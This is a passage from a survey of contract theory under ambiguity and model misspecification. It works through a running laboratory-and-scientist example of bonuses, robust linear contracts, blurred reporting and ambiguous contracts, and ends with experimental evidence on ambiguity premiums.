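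Strzalecki replies that choices across different sources of uncertainty can separate distrust from risk aversion. Suppose, ignoring effort, that the laboratory offers the scientist 5.67 if a wheel with a known 60 per cent chance stops on red, or the same amount if the new method, with its estimated 60 per cent chance, succeeds. A person who is only risk-averse is indifferent between the two bets. A risk-neutral scientist with λ = 0.5 values the bet on the wheel at 3.40 and the bet on the method at 1.66, because he doesn't distrust the wheel. The same pattern appears in Ellsberg's two-urn experiment, which Strzalecki proposes using to measure distrust. The sure amount a person would accept in place of a bet on the urn with known proportions reveals the curvature of his utility for money. Given that curvature, the sure amount he would accept in place of a bet on the urn with unknown proportions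 reveals λ.

Strzalecki's axioms also explain why the penalty takes the form of relative entropy. He begins with the broad class of variational preferences, under which a person may attach almost any penalty to each model, and adds Savage's sure-thing principle. Variational preferences require that adding the same utility to every outcome never changes a ranking. The sure-thing principle requires the person to evaluate each state separately, through some function φ of utility, and then average over states. The only functions φ that meet both requirements and allow for caution are straight lines, which give expected utility, and negative exponentials, which give the multiplier criterion. Relative entropy is therefore the only measure of distance between models that fits both requirements. The theorem needs at least three separate events that matter to the person.

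This theory of distrust rests on the sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's subjects violate, but it can still explain some of their choices. In Strzalecki's setting, each state leads to a lottery with known odds, and a person can be more averse to uncertainty about the state than to the lottery. This explains the choices between the two urns, but not those in the 90-ball urn if the colours themselves are the states, because a preference that reverses when yellow becomes a winning colour then violates the sure-thing principle. Explaining that reversal requires treating the mix of balls as the uncertain state and the draw as a lottery with known odds. The person then doubts the weights on different mixes but trusts the probabilities within each mix, which is ambiguity and not misspecification.

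Strzalecki also gives a version without any objective odds, in which a person faces two subjective sources of uncertainty and is more averse to one than to the other. That version suits the laboratory better than Mudekereza's assumption of a common λ. The scientist has run the old protocol for years and has much less reason to distrust its success rate. Suppose he trusts the 0.3 completely and applies λ only to the new method. The gain he perceives, before effort, becomes

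−(1/λ) log(1 − θ + θe^(−λb)) − pb.

The first term has a ceiling, while the second keeps growing with the bonus. The gain therefore peaks and then falls. Its highest value is 1/λ times the divergence of the old protocol's success rate from the new method's, which is 0.18/λ in the running example, a third of the earlier capacity. At λ = 0.15, the agent needs a bonus of 4.69 to switch to the new method, compared with 3.49 if he distrusted both methods. A bonus of 15 would send him back to the old protocol, because when the bonus is that large he prefers a success rate he trusts, even if it is lower. Above λ = 0.184, no bonus can get him to switch. Distrust of both methods therefore harms innovation less than distrust of the new one alone.

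A value of λ measured with small urn bets gives implausible results at larger stakes. Suppose a risk-neutral person would pay $50 for a bet on the known urn with a prize of $100, and $40 for the same bet on the unknown urn. His λ is then about 0.0082 per dollar. If he applied this λ to both methods in the laboratory, the incentive capacity would be 0.56/0.0082, or about $68. No bonus could get him to do anything unproven that took more than $68 worth of effort, even if he expected the new method to double his success rate. Few people are like this. Exponential utility for money has the same problem, since moderate caution about small bets implies extreme caution about large ones. Giving u some curvature changes the figures, but a λ estimated from small bets still can't simply be applied to a scientist's salary. Mudekereza's ceiling is a serious obstacle only if people remain this distrustful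 when the stakes are as large as the project's.

Distrust differs from risk aversion in two further ways. First, once the scientist has several models for the new method, average robust control no longer reduces to a single utility function. With the list of 0.5 and 0.7 and λ = 0.5, he needs a bonus of 5.01, whereas a risk-averse scientist who averaged the two models to 0.6 would need 5.67. Second, in Lanzani's account, λ changes over time, rising when the listed models explain past results badly and falling when they explain them well. A scientist with constant risk aversion would revise his estimate of θ after an unexplained success, but he would have no reason to become more cautious about betting on it.

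## When the principal is also unsure

So far only the scientist has had doubts. The laboratory has used θ = 0.6 to work out what a contract will cost and whether innovation is worth paying for, although nobody has tried the new method. A more cautious laboratory might doubt that figure. It might also worry that the scientist has options it doesn't know about, or that it has misjudged his beliefs. If it knows his beliefs and options, its doubts about θ affect only how valuable a success must be before it will pay, not the bonus he needs. Otherwise, it may offer more than the smallest bonus that would work.

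### Pessimism on both sides

Suppose the laboratory and the scientist both follow maxmin and consider the same range of success rates. The table compares this laboratory with one that trusts its figures.

| Rates uncertain by 0.1 | Laboratory's view | Bonus | Threshold, penalties allowed | Threshold, limited liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method only | Trusts its figures | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
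| New method only | Uses the worst rate | 5.00 | 5.00 | 12.50 |
| Both methods | Trusts its figures | 3.33 | 4.44 | 6.67 |
| Both methods | Uses the worst rates | 3.33 | 3.33 | 5.56 |

When only the new method is uncertain, the pessimistic laboratory's threshold under limited liability rises to 12.50, the same as when both parties took the success rate to be 0.5. When both methods are uncertain, the laboratory still counts on 30 extra successes per hundred attempts but expects to pay the bonus only 50 per cent of the time instead of 60, so its pessimism makes it more willing to innovate.

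If penalties are possible, shared pessimism also removes the ambiguity premium. Both sides now assign the same probability to the agent earning the bonus, so the laboratory expects to pay exactly 1, the cost of his effort.

### Actions the principal does not know about

A laboratory may know the odds of both methods but not everything the scientist could do. He might have a shortcut that takes no effort and succeeds fairly often. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studies a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions, thinks he may have any others, and judges each contract by the lowest expected profit it could bring her. Both sides care only about expected money, and limited liability applies.

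Such a principal can protect herself by giving the agent a fixed share of output. Suppose he gets one third, and an action she knows about would leave him 400 after subtracting the cost of his effort. He will switch to another action only if it leaves him at least 400, so his pay will be at least 400 whatever he does. She receives twice his pay, so she gets at least 800.

In the running example, a bonus of b gives the scientist θb − k if he innovates. He prefers an effortless shortcut only if its success rate is at least θ − k/b, so the laboratory's profit is at least

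(θ − k/b)(V − b).

A higher bonus leaves the laboratory less from each success but rules out more of the bad shortcuts. The guarantee is largest at b = √(kV/θ), where it equals (√(θV) − √k)².

With V = 20, the usual bonus of 3.33 guarantees the laboratory a profit of only 5, because the scientist might find an effortless action that succeeds just over 30 per cent of the time. Paying no bonus and keeping the routine yields 6, assuming, as Carroll does, that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. A bonus of 5.77 guarantees 6.07, because the scientist would then reject any effortless action that succeeds less than 43 per cent of the time. The affordability threshold, now based on guaranteed profit, rises from 6.67 to 19.4.

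With only two outcomes, any bonus is a fixed share of V, so here the doubt affects only the size of the payment. Carroll's main result is that a fixed share remains the best contract with any number of outcomes. A contract that pays only for a great success, for example, might lead the agent to take a gamble that usually produces nothing. The proof starts with an arbitrary contract and finds the combination of expected output and expected pay that is worst for the principal. It then draws a straight line through that point that lies on or above the contract at every level of output. Paying according to the line leaves the agent at least as well off under the actions the principal knows about, and gives the principal at least as good a guarantee.

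The result still holds if the principal fears just one additional action, provided that it could be anything. It also holds if she knows the least effort needed to produce any given expected output. However, *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that whenever the best fixed contract gives the agent a positive share, the principal gets a strictly better guarantee by choosing at random among linear contracts. This helps only if she believes that randomizing protects her from the worst case.

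Carroll's argument assumes that the principal and the agent agree on the odds of each action, even if the principal does not know which actions exist. This agreement lets her infer her own expected profit from his willingness to take an action. A distrustful agent violates the assumption. Suppose the scientist believes that a shortcut succeeds 43 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 10 per cent. At V = 20 and a bonus of 5.77, he may take it, and the laboratory earns 1.42 instead of 6.07.

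If the scientist never rates an action more highly than the laboratory does, a weaker guarantee still holds. With ε = 0.1 he values innovation at 0.5b − k, so 0.5 replaces θ in the formula. The threshold is then 39.4, compared with 10 for a laboratory that knows all his options. His doubts are therefore even more expensive for a laboratory that has to guard against shortcuts.

With more than two outcomes, a fixed share may no longer be the best contract. It pays a different amount for every outcome, and Rigotti found that such differences in pay give a pessimistic agent more to fear and so raise the principal's cost.

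Limited liability also matters. Without it, the laboratory could sell the project to a trusting scientist, and his choices would no longer affect its profit. A scientist with doubts would pay less for the project.

### Contracts that run for years

In a long relationship, the principal can motivate the agent with promises of future pay as well as immediate bonuses. Miao and Rivera (2013), in *Robust Contracts in Continuous Time*, study investors who finance a manager's project but cannot see whether he works. The investors keep a running total of the future pay they have promised him, which rises with good results and falls with bad ones. They pay him cash when the total reaches an upper limit and liquidate the project if it falls to zero. His incentives are stronger when the total responds more sharply to results.

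In the standard version of this model, the investors make the manager's promised pay respond to cash flows just strongly enough to keep him working. A stronger response would make the promised total more volatile and so more likely to hit zero, at which point the project is liquidated. Miao and Rivera use the multiplier criterion to introduce two separate doubts. In one case, the investors distrust the model of the project's cash flows, while the manager trusts it. When the promised total is low, the investors still worry most about liquidation and keep his incentives at the minimum. When it is high, they worry more about the model and strengthen his incentives so that he bears more of the uncertainty. They also pay less for the project's shares and debt, so some profitable projects don't get funded.

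In the other case, the investors trust the cash flows but don't know what the manager believes about them. His incentives then stay at the minimum throughout, and the investors demand no extra return for uncertainty. Two firms with equally cautious investors may therefore give their managers different performance pay, depending on whether the investors are unsure about the business or about what the manager believes.

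Incentives are even stronger if the principal is unsure how much the agent dislikes the work. *Ambiguity in Dynamic Contracts* (Szydlowski, 2012) assumes the principal knows only that the agent's effort cost lies between two bounds and may change over time. She always sets incentives for the highest possible cost, because he might otherwise shirk. In the running example, if k could be anywhere from 1 to 1.5, a laboratory that wanted to be sure of innovation would have to offer 5 instead of 3.33.

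How much she promises him beyond that depends on his record. After good results, she already owes him a lot, so her worst case is a high effort cost, which makes the debt grow faster. She therefore promises more than she would if she knew the cost. After bad results, she wants the debt to grow so that she doesn't have to fire him. Her worst case is then a low effort cost, which slows that growth, and she promises too little. An agent whose true cost is high may then shirk when he is close to being fired, since he has little chance of collecting what she has promised.

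In these two models the agent has no doubts of his own. *Moral Hazard, Dynamic Incentives, and Ambiguous Perceptions* makes both sides pessimistic about how effort affects average output, and finds that incentives become weaker. The agent discounts promised pay more when it depends more on performance, so strong incentives cost the principal more, and she also expects less output from his effort. She therefore ties pay less closely to results and accepts less effort.

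The principal and the agent could fear different things, since the principal gains from high output but may have to pay more for it. Under the best contract, though, both have the same worst case, the lowest productivity in the range. In the first table, the laboratory and the scientist likewise both used a rate of 0.5. An outsider who saw only the contract couldn't tell whether the parties were pessimistic about a good technology or realistic about a poor one.

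The finding that doubt on both sides flattens pay concerns doubt about average output, and it may not hold for other kinds of doubt. *Moral Hazard under Ambiguity* (Mastrolia and Possamaï, 2018) studies two parties who agree on how effort affects the average but are unsure how much output fluctuates around it. Each considers a range of volatilities and prepares for the worst. The best contract has one part that is linear in final output and another that is linear in the fluctuations measured along the way, so it can shift uncertainty about volatility from one party to the other.

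If the two ranges don't overlap, each side is certain that the other is wrong about something they will both be able to measure. The principal can exploit this with ever larger bets on volatility, and her utility approaches the highest level her preferences allow. Mastrolia and Possamaï compare this to arbitrage, a riskless profit from inconsistent prices. No real principal could do this, so a usable model has to assume that the ranges overlap.

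### How investors and entrepreneurs divide the returns

The laboratory owns its project and pays the scientist for a success. In a start-up, the entrepreneur does the work and usually keeps whatever the investors don't take, so the contract has to divide the whole return. In *Robust Security Design*, Lee and Rajan (2018) assume that both sides use the multiplier criterion and ask what kind of security the entrepreneur should sell.

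Suppose first that the investors can see his effort. Write λ_I for their distrust and λ_E for his. When returns are high enough that limited liability doesn't bind, an efficient contract gives the investors a fraction

λ_E / (λ_E + λ_I)

of each additional dollar. If he is three times as distrustful as they are, they get 75 cents and he gets 25. The less distrustful side takes more of the uncertain return because it discounts that return less. In practice, such a contract resembles shares combined with debt, or debt that the investors can convert into shares.

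Hidden effort changes the division because, to motivate the entrepreneur, the contract must give him less and the investors more when returns are low. In an earlier model without distrust, Robert Innes found that this makes ordinary debt the best security, as long as neither side's payment may fall when returns rise. The entrepreneur then keeps everything above a fixed repayment. With distrust on both sides, Lee and Rajan find that debt is best only when the entrepreneur has little distrust and the investors have much more. If neither side is very distrustful, convertible debt is best. If the entrepreneur is highly distrustful, the investors' payment rises with returns much as it would if they held shares, because he puts a low value on a large but uncertain payoff.

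Lee and Rajan point to venture capital as evidence. In a sample of 213 deals studied by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, the investors always kept a substantial claim on high returns, most often through convertible preferred stock. This pattern fits the theory, but convertible securities also make sense if the investors have to exert effort of their own, and the data include no measure of distrust.

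Sometimes the person with the new idea is more confident than the person funding it. In *Contracting for Innovation under Ambiguity*, Amarante, Ghossoub and Phelps (2012) describe an entrepreneur who has imagined possibilities nobody else had considered and holds a single probability model of them. A financier who hears about the idea has no basis for choosing one model, so he considers every model consistent with what he already believed. He values the project by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. A financier who looks only at the worst case never becomes the entrepreneur's partner.

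A laboratory can be too pessimistic to pay for innovation even when the scientist is easy to motivate. Suppose the scientist trusts the 0.6 and needs a bonus of 3.33, while the laboratory thinks the new method could succeed at any rate from 0 to 1. If the laboratory puts weight w on the worst case and the rest on the best, it values innovation at (1 − w)(V − 3.33), compared with 0.3V for the routine. At w = 0.5, it prefers innovation only when V is above 8.33. At w = 0.7 or above, it won't pay for innovation however valuable success is.

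### Finding out what the agent believes

A principal who doesn't know the agent's beliefs can pay enough to cover the most pessimistic ones. If the laboratory thinks the scientist's ε could be anything from 0 to 0.1, a bonus of 5 will certainly get him to innovate. But if he trusts the model, he would have innovated for an expected pay of 2 instead of 3.

Rosenthal extends this reasoning to projects with many possible levels of output and effort. Paying the agent a fixed share of output often gives the principal the best guarantee, with the share set for the belief under which extra effort raises expected output the least. The reason differs from Carroll's: under a fixed share, the agent's choice depends only on how much output he expects from each level of effort, so the principal doesn't need to know how he thinks output varies around that average. But if she thinks he might believe that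 effort achieves nothing, no share will be large enough to motivate him.

The principal could instead try to learn what the agent believes. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a principal who knows how the environment works and hires an agent with a mistaken model of it. The project moves between five states, and the agent chooses among three actions in each. The principal sees his choices and knows what they cost him, but she pays him based only on how the state changes.

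If the principal already knows the agent's model, she can profit from his mistake. She promises larger payments than she would if they shared the true model, but pays out less because he overestimates how often he will earn them. This advantage depends on the agent being confidently wrong, and a maxmin scientist would turn down such a bet.

When the principal doesn't know the agent's model, she starts with a list of about 300 candidates and treats them as equally likely. In each round she draws one candidate according to its current probability, offers the cheapest contract that would work if that candidate were correct, and watches what the agent does. His actions are her only evidence about his beliefs, because the state changes according to the true model regardless of what he believes.

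Yılmaz and colleagues measure the cost of learning as regret, the gap between the principal's profit and what she would have earned if she had known the agent's model, added up over 200 rounds. When each round had three steps and her list of candidates contained his true model, she identified it and her contracts approached the best ones. With only one step per round, she saw too few of his choices and sometimes failed to rule out wrong models. If the list left out his true model, she was not guaranteed to settle on one candidate, even when one was very close to the truth. Small errors about his model could also be expensive, and her losses were lower when the list contained more models similar to his.

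In the running example, suppose V = 20, limited liability applies, and the laboratory thinks ε is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1. It can see which method the scientist uses but can pay only for success. A bonus of 5 is safe and leaves the laboratory 9 a year. If it tries a bonus of 3.33 for a year, it earns 10 if he trusts the model, but only 5 if he doubts it and runs the old protocol. On average, trying the lower bonus costs 1.50 in the first year and saves 0.50 in each later year, so the laboratory needs three more years to break even.

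A scientist who realizes he is being tested can make the test useless. At a bonus of 3.33, a trusting scientist earns 1 after effort with either method. He therefore loses nothing by running the old protocol for a year to look like a doubter, and his gain from the job rises to 2 a year once the bonus reaches 5. The simulated agent never does this, because he responds to each contract on its own. The simulation also lets the principal watch the agent's actions. A laboratory that sees only successes and failures would learn far more slowly, since a single failure could mean that the scientist rejected the new method or that he tried it and was unlucky.

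## What the principal can do besides paying more

A laboratory that understands its scientist's doubts may be able to reduce them instead of paying him more to work despite them. It can describe the project differently, change what he hears about early results, or hire someone who worries less. It can also exploit his caution by leaving his pay vague.

### Presenting several models instead of one

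Suppose the laboratory can summarise the evidence for the new method either as a single success rate of 0.6 or as two equally likely models of the chemistry, with rates of 0.4 and 0.8, which also average 0.6. Mudekereza proves that if the agent accepts the weights on the models but distrusts each model, presenting the more varied list of models never raises the principal's wage bill, provided the average stays the same and nothing changes for the other actions.

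The limit on incentives explains why. A distrustful scientist never values his chance of a bonus above the penalty for imagining certain failure, (1/λ) log(1/(1 − θ)). This limit is 0.92/λ for a success rate θ of 0.6. For rates of 0.4 and 0.8, it is 0.51/λ and 1.61/λ, which average 1.06/λ. The optimistic model adds more than the pessimistic one takes away because the penalty grows ever faster as the success rate approaches one. Subtracting the old protocol's limit of 0.36/λ leaves an incentive capacity of 0.56/λ with the single rate and 0.70/λ with the pair. With an effort cost of 1, the highest distrust a bonus can overcome therefore rises from 0.56 to 0.70.

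| Success rates presented | Bonus if he distrusts each model (λ = 0.5) | No bonus works once λ reaches | Bonus if he doubts only the weights (α = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.67 | 0.56 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 or 0.7 | 5.01 | 0.59 | 4.32 |
| 0.4 or 0.8 | 4.00 | 0.70 | 8.61 |

The last column describes an agent who follows the smooth ambiguity criterion and believes that one of the models is right but doesn't know which. He has nothing to doubt when given a single rate, but a varied list makes him worry about the lower rate. Mudekereza acknowledges that the result fails for this agent. It also fails for an agent who distrusts every model and judges a contract by the lowest value on the list. This second agent considers only the 0.4, so no bonus works once λ reaches 0.15.

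Mudekereza concludes that managers should not hide uncertainty from employees who fear misspecification. To follow this advice, the laboratory has to know which kind of scientist it employs. It can't tell from a refusal, because both scientists in the table refuse when offered the pair of models and a bonus of 3.33.

The laboratory would learn more by letting the scientist choose between projects. Suppose two projects each pay a bonus of 4 for success. In the first, all the evidence points to a success rate of 60 per cent, and in the second it points equally to 40 and 80 per cent. A scientist who distrusts each model values his chance of the bonus at 1.46 in the first project and 1.60 in the second, so he chooses the second. One who doubts only the weights values it at 2.40 and 1.74, so he chooses the first. The laboratory can see from the choice which description to use, without measuring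 λ or α. A scientist who follows Savage is indifferent between the projects, so the presentation makes no difference to him.

Many people probably have both doubts. Mudekereza mentions a criterion with a separate penalty for each, in which ξ measures distrust of the weights as λ measures distrust of the models. If the agent considers every possible set of weights, his value for a contract, before effort, is

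−(1/ξ) log E_μ[ M_q^(ξ/λ) ], where M_q = E_q[exp(−λu)].

When ξ equals λ, the exponent is one and only the average model matters, so the two descriptions are equivalent. The varied list helps if the agent distrusts the models more than the weights, and hurts if the reverse is true. The choice between projects still shows which he distrusts more.

### How far the laboratory can tilt the weights

Changing the average is more tempting than changing the spread. If the laboratory gave the 0.8 model a weight of 60 per cent instead of 50, the bonus at λ = 0.5 would fall from 4.00 to 3.28. This more optimistic weighting would also lower the bonus for a scientist who trusts everything he hears, from 3.33 to 2.94.

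Mudekereza limits this temptation with a cost of credibility. The laboratory starts from baseline weights that its record supports, and pays a penalty of 1/ρ times the relative entropy between the weights it announces and the baseline. The best announcement is then

weight on model q ∝ baseline weight × exp( ρ[S(q) − W(q)] ).

S(q) measures how much model q helps to satisfy the participation and incentive constraints, and W(q) is the expected wage bill if q is right. The laboratory therefore favours models that make the scientist more willing to innovate, but less so if those models imply that it would often have to pay the bonus.

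The term W(q) appears because the laboratory calculates its expected wage bill from the weights it announces, as though it believed them. If it privately kept to the baseline, its expected wage bill would not depend on the announcement and W(q) would drop out. A scientist who knows that optimism saves the laboratory money has reason to discount the announcement. The penalty stands in for this reaction, but nothing in the model ties its size to how a suspicious scientist would reason.

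### Blurring the first result

Mudekereza's other remedies are for a project that runs for two years, where an early success that the models explain poorly can leave the scientist so distrustful that no bonus will keep him innovating. After each result, he shifts weight towards the models that predicted it, by Bayes' rule. He also resets his distrust to

λ = −(1/γ) log(probability of the result under the model that fits it best).

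An unlikely result therefore makes him more distrustful, and a higher γ means that surprises affect him less.

Suppose the new method's success rate is either 0.05 or 0.6, the agent initially gives the two rates equal weight, and γ = 0.5. A first-year success raises his weight on 0.6 to 92 per cent, but it also sets λ at 0.51/0.5 = 1.02. His incentive capacity is then 0.48, less than half of what his effort costs him. If he trusted the models, a bonus of 3.88 would be enough.

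The laboratory could respond by telling him less. Suppose it reports every success as "favourable" and also reports a share s of failures that way, chosen at random. Under the 0.6 model, he then hears a favourable report with probability 0.6 + 0.4s, which is less surprising than a success. A scientist who was sure of the 0.6 model could be motivated as long as λ did not exceed 0.56. To keep λ within that limit, s must satisfy

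−(1/0.5) log(0.6 + 0.4s) ≤ 0.56, or 0.6 + 0.4s ≥ 0.756,

which gives s ≥ 0.39. Mudekereza proves that, among all two-grade reports that never mark a success as unfavourable, this one meets the limit while misreporting the fewest failures.

The remedy doesn't work in this example. The limit of 0.56 is for someone who is certain of the 0.6 model, but a report that covers 39 per cent of failures is weak evidence for that model, and his weight on it rises only to 64 per cent. The report almost halves his distrust but also takes away much of the good news, so his capacity comes out at 0.45, slightly lower than if he had learned of the success.

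Further blurring does eventually help, because some bonus for success will motivate the agent once the laboratory reports more than about 82 per cent of failures as favourable. But the report is then so uninformative that the bonus has to be very large. At 90 per cent, it must be nearly 20.

Mudekereza also proves the stronger result that any amount of blurring is enough if the success rate in the pessimistic model is close enough to zero. The scientist keeps some weight on that model after a blurred report, and the proof relies on paying him for failure, which he could cause on purpose. If the model's success rate were 0.001 instead of 0.05, blurring 39 per cent of failures would raise his capacity to 2.65. If he were paid bonuses only for success, it would stay at 0.44.

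Blurring also shifts distrust from the favourable report to the unfavourable one. An unfavourable report now covers only some of the failures, so it is rarer and more surprising than a plain failure, and λ after it is 1.09 instead of 0.10. This does no harm here, because the laboratory would rather return to the old protocol after a failure anyway, but it would matter in a project worth continuing after a setback.

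Mudekereza presents this policy as a second kind of tolerance for failure. Manso's 2011 theory of incentives for innovation recommends tolerance in pay, so that an early failure doesn't cost the agent much, while this policy applies tolerance to the appraisal. The laboratory has to commit to its reporting rule before it knows the result, and keep the scientist from learning the result on his own. That may be possible if a chemist sends samples to another group for testing, but not if he measures the compound himself.

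The benefit also depends on an odd feature of the updating rule. If every report is favourable, a favourable report has probability one under every model, and λ falls to zero. A scientist who began the project with some distrust would lose all of it on hearing a message he knew was uninformative. He seems more likely to keep his initial distrust. If so, the laboratory can use blurred reports to prevent a surprise from adding to his doubts, but not to remove doubts he already had.

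### Hiring people whom surprises affect less

If the laboratory can't control what its scientists see, it can try to hire those with a high γ. Candidates may not reveal this trait when asked, so Mudekereza has the principal offer two contracts and let each candidate choose. The routine track never exposes a scientist to surprises about the new method, so its value to him doesn't depend on γ. On the innovation track, his pay after a first success depends on the second result. Someone who expects to become very distrustful after a success places little value on that pay.

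Suppose the innovation track offers a bonus of 5 for a second success after the first. A scientist with γ = 2 expects to keep innovating in the second year and values that year at 1.06 after effort. A scientist with γ = 0.5 expects to return to the old protocol and values the year at 0.35. The laboratory can set the rest of the pay so that the value of the routine track falls between the values the two scientists place on the innovation track. The first scientist then chooses the innovation track, and the second chooses the routine track. In this example, a success bonus can keep a scientist innovating only if his γ is above about 1.04.

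The result holds only if everyone on the innovation track innovates in the first year, whatever his γ, and no one on the routine track does. It also requires that candidates differ only in γ and know their own. Real candidates also differ in how hard they find the work, how much they dislike risk and how promising they think the method is. A chemist may choose the innovation track because he finds the work easy, and still lose confidence after the first unexplained success.

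A more serious objection is that sensitivity to unexplained evidence can be useful. In Mudekereza's account of LK-99, the scientist who lost faith in the roadmap was right, since an impurity had caused the early success. A laboratory that had screened out people like him would have scaled up the wrong material. Screening for a high γ makes sense when scientists overreact to surprises, but the model has no measure of how strongly they should react. The same objection applies to blurred reports, which can hide a real fault in the roadmap.

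### Replacing the scientist who succeeded

The laboratory could also wait for the first success and hand the project to a new scientist. Mudekereza assumes that the newcomer learns of the success and updates the weights on the models, but keeps the level of distrust he arrived with. Replacing the old scientist then makes continued innovation possible if the effort cost is above his capacity and below the newcomer's.

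In the example, this holds for any newcomer whose λ is below 0.49. At λ = 0.3 he needs a bonus of 4.62, while no bonus would be enough for his predecessor. If the laboratory can't charge penalties, recruiting costs 5, and the old protocol still earns 10 for each success, replacement is profitable once the project has become valuable enough that a further success with the new method is worth more than about 19. Mudekereza suggests that this may help explain why some start-ups replace their founders after a milestone. Standard theory, by contrast, usually recommends replacing people after early failures.

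All of this assumes that the newcomer's distrust doesn't change. But he sees the same success and has the same models, so if he applied the same updating rule with the same γ, he too would arrive at λ = 1.02, and the laboratory would gain nothing from the 5 it paid.

One possible defence is that people react more strongly to surprises they have lived through than to ones they read about in a file. That may be true, but the model assumes this psychological claim without defending it. Another possible defence is that the first scientist knows something that isn't in the file, such as an audit result showing an impurity. In that case, the newcomer is willing to continue only because the laboratory hasn't told him something that would give him good reason to leave.

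The policy may also be expensive in the first year. A scientist who expects to lose his post if he succeeds will want compensation in advance, unless keeping the post for the second year is worth no more to him than his outside option. Mudekereza's result assumes that the agent already innovates in the first year, so it doesn't include this cost. Moving the scientist to other work at the same pay would reduce it.

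### Making the pay itself ambiguous

The principal can also use the agent's ambiguity aversion to her advantage, as Paul Dütting, Michal Feldman, Daniel Peretz and Larry Samuelson show in *Ambiguous Contracts*. They build on a 2017 paper by Alfredo Di Tillio, Nenad Kos and Matthias Messner, in which a seller keeps the terms of sale vague to get more from an ambiguity-averse buyer. In their model, the agent doesn't know which of several payment rules will apply, so he judges each action by the rule that makes it least attractive.

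In an example adapted from *Ambiguous Contracts*, a laboratory wants its scientist to discover a new conductor or a new magnet, each worth 2. He can work on neither at no cost, on one at a cost of 0.25 with a half chance of finding it, or on both at a cost of 0.75. Working on both always yields one discovery, which is equally likely to be the conductor or the magnet. His pay can't be negative.

With a clear contract that pays t for either discovery, he works on both if

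t − 0.75 ≥ 0.5t − 0.25, or t ≥ 1.

The laboratory pays 1 and keeps 1. Suppose the contract instead promises 1.50 for "the discovery of greater strategic value", without specifying which discovery that is. If the agent works on both the conductor and the magnet, he expects 0.75 under either reading, which just covers his cost. If he works on only one, he fears that the bonus is for the other and expects to lose 0.25. He therefore works on both, and the laboratory pays 0.75 and keeps 1.25.

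The vagueness makes every shortcut look bad under some reading of the contract, without making the action the principal wants look any worse. The scientist must believe that each reading is possible, so the model requires the principal to expect the same profit under all of them when he does what she wants. Otherwise he would assume that she will pick the cheapest one. This requirement costs her nothing, because she can scale down any payment rule that is too generous without weakening the incentive.

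A vague contract can also induce actions that no clear contract can, and occasionally it benefits both sides. If no outcome has a negative value for the principal, vagueness can multiply her profit by at most the number of actions minus one. She never needs more payment rules than there are actions to deter, and each rule needs to pay for only one outcome. If actions that take more effort always make better outcomes relatively more likely, two rules are enough, one to deter too little effort and one to deter too much.

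Making the contract ambiguous doesn't help in the running example, because the old protocol is the only alternative to deter. One payment rule is enough to deter it, and a contract with one payment rule isn't ambiguous. The saving in the conductor example also depends on limited liability. If the laboratory could charge the scientist 0.25 for finding nothing and pay 0.75 for either discovery, a clear contract would cost it the same 0.75.

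A scientist can protect himself against the vague bonus by randomising. He tosses a coin and works on the conductor if it lands heads and on the magnet if it lands tails. He finds each a quarter of the time, so under either reading of the bonus he expects 0.25 × 1.50 = 0.375. After his cost of 0.25, he keeps 0.125, which is better than the zero he gets from working on both. To make him work on both, the laboratory must raise the vague bonus to 2, which brings its expected payment back to 1, the same as under the clear contract.

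Dütting and colleagues prove that this always happens. They treat the problem as a game in which the agent picks a mixture of actions and the principal picks a payment rule from all those that would cost her the same. By the min-max theorem, it makes no difference who moves first, so some single rule restrains the agent just as well as the whole vague set does. Howard Raiffa made a similar point about Ellsberg's urns in 1961. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, which turns the ambiguity into ordinary risk.

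The defence works only if the scientist follows through on the coin toss. If it lands heads, he must work on the conductor alone, and under the worst reading he again expects to lose 0.25. If he re-evaluates then, he will drop the plan. Whether vagueness helps the principal therefore depends on whether the scientist judges his options before or after the toss, which maxmin alone doesn't settle.

Agents who can't randomise may insist on simpler terms. A class of contracts is safe from this tactic if, for any two contracts in it, one pays at least as much as the other for every outcome. Contracts that pay a share of output have this property. An agent who doesn't know whether he will get 20 or 30 per cent assumes 20 whichever action he takes, so the principal might as well offer 20. Carroll derived linear contracts by assuming a principal who feared actions she didn't know about, but here they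 protect the agent from the principal. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025), which studies the same tactic, also draws this contrast, noting that the principal creates the ambiguity and the agent is averse to it.

An agent may also be unsure of his pay without being averse to ambiguity. In *Hiring for An Uncertain Task* (2024), the payment rule depends on a fact about the project that the agent can't observe. The principal designs a signal for him to see, and he assigns ordinary probabilities to the rules that might apply. She chooses the signal and the payments together. Hiding which rule applies gives her more ways to motivate him than revealing it would.

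## Evidence from experiments and firms

A laboratory needs these remedies only if people react to doubt roughly as the theory assumes: they dislike ambiguity or misspecification, this dislike raises the bonus they need, and the higher bonus leads to less innovation. Experimenters have measured the dislike fairly well. There is less evidence on bonuses and innovation, and most of it is indirect.

### What people pay to avoid unknown odds

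Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, had 125 students at Bocconi University bet on the colour of a card. A correct guess paid €20 and a wrong one nothing, and each student chose which colour would win. The decks differed in what the students knew about them:

- **Known odds:** half the cards were black and half were red.
- **Two-stage risk:** the deck came from a pile in which half the decks were 25 per cent black and half were 75 per cent black.
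- **Ambiguity:** the pile held the same two kinds of deck, in unknown proportions.
- **Misspecification:** at least half the pile consisted of those two kinds, and the other decks could have any composition.
- **Fully unknown:** the students knew nothing about the composition.

The students also faced versions of the three middle bets in which the two kinds of deck were all red and all black. For each bet, they made twelve choices between the bet and a sure amount. The amount at which a student switched measured the bet's value to him. The table gives the average drop in value, in euros, from adding each feature to a bet with an expected payoff of €10.

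| Feature added | All-red or all-black decks | 25 or 75 per cent black | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, with known odds | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.74 |
| Ambiguity | 1.11 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Misspecification | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The students gave up 8.4 per cent of their expected payoff to avoid ambiguity and another 5.3 per cent to avoid misspecification. The averages include students who gave usable answers in only one version, so they are not exact midpoints. The students paid no detectable premium to avoid the simple bet with known odds, so risk aversion can't explain the other premiums, at least for stakes this small.

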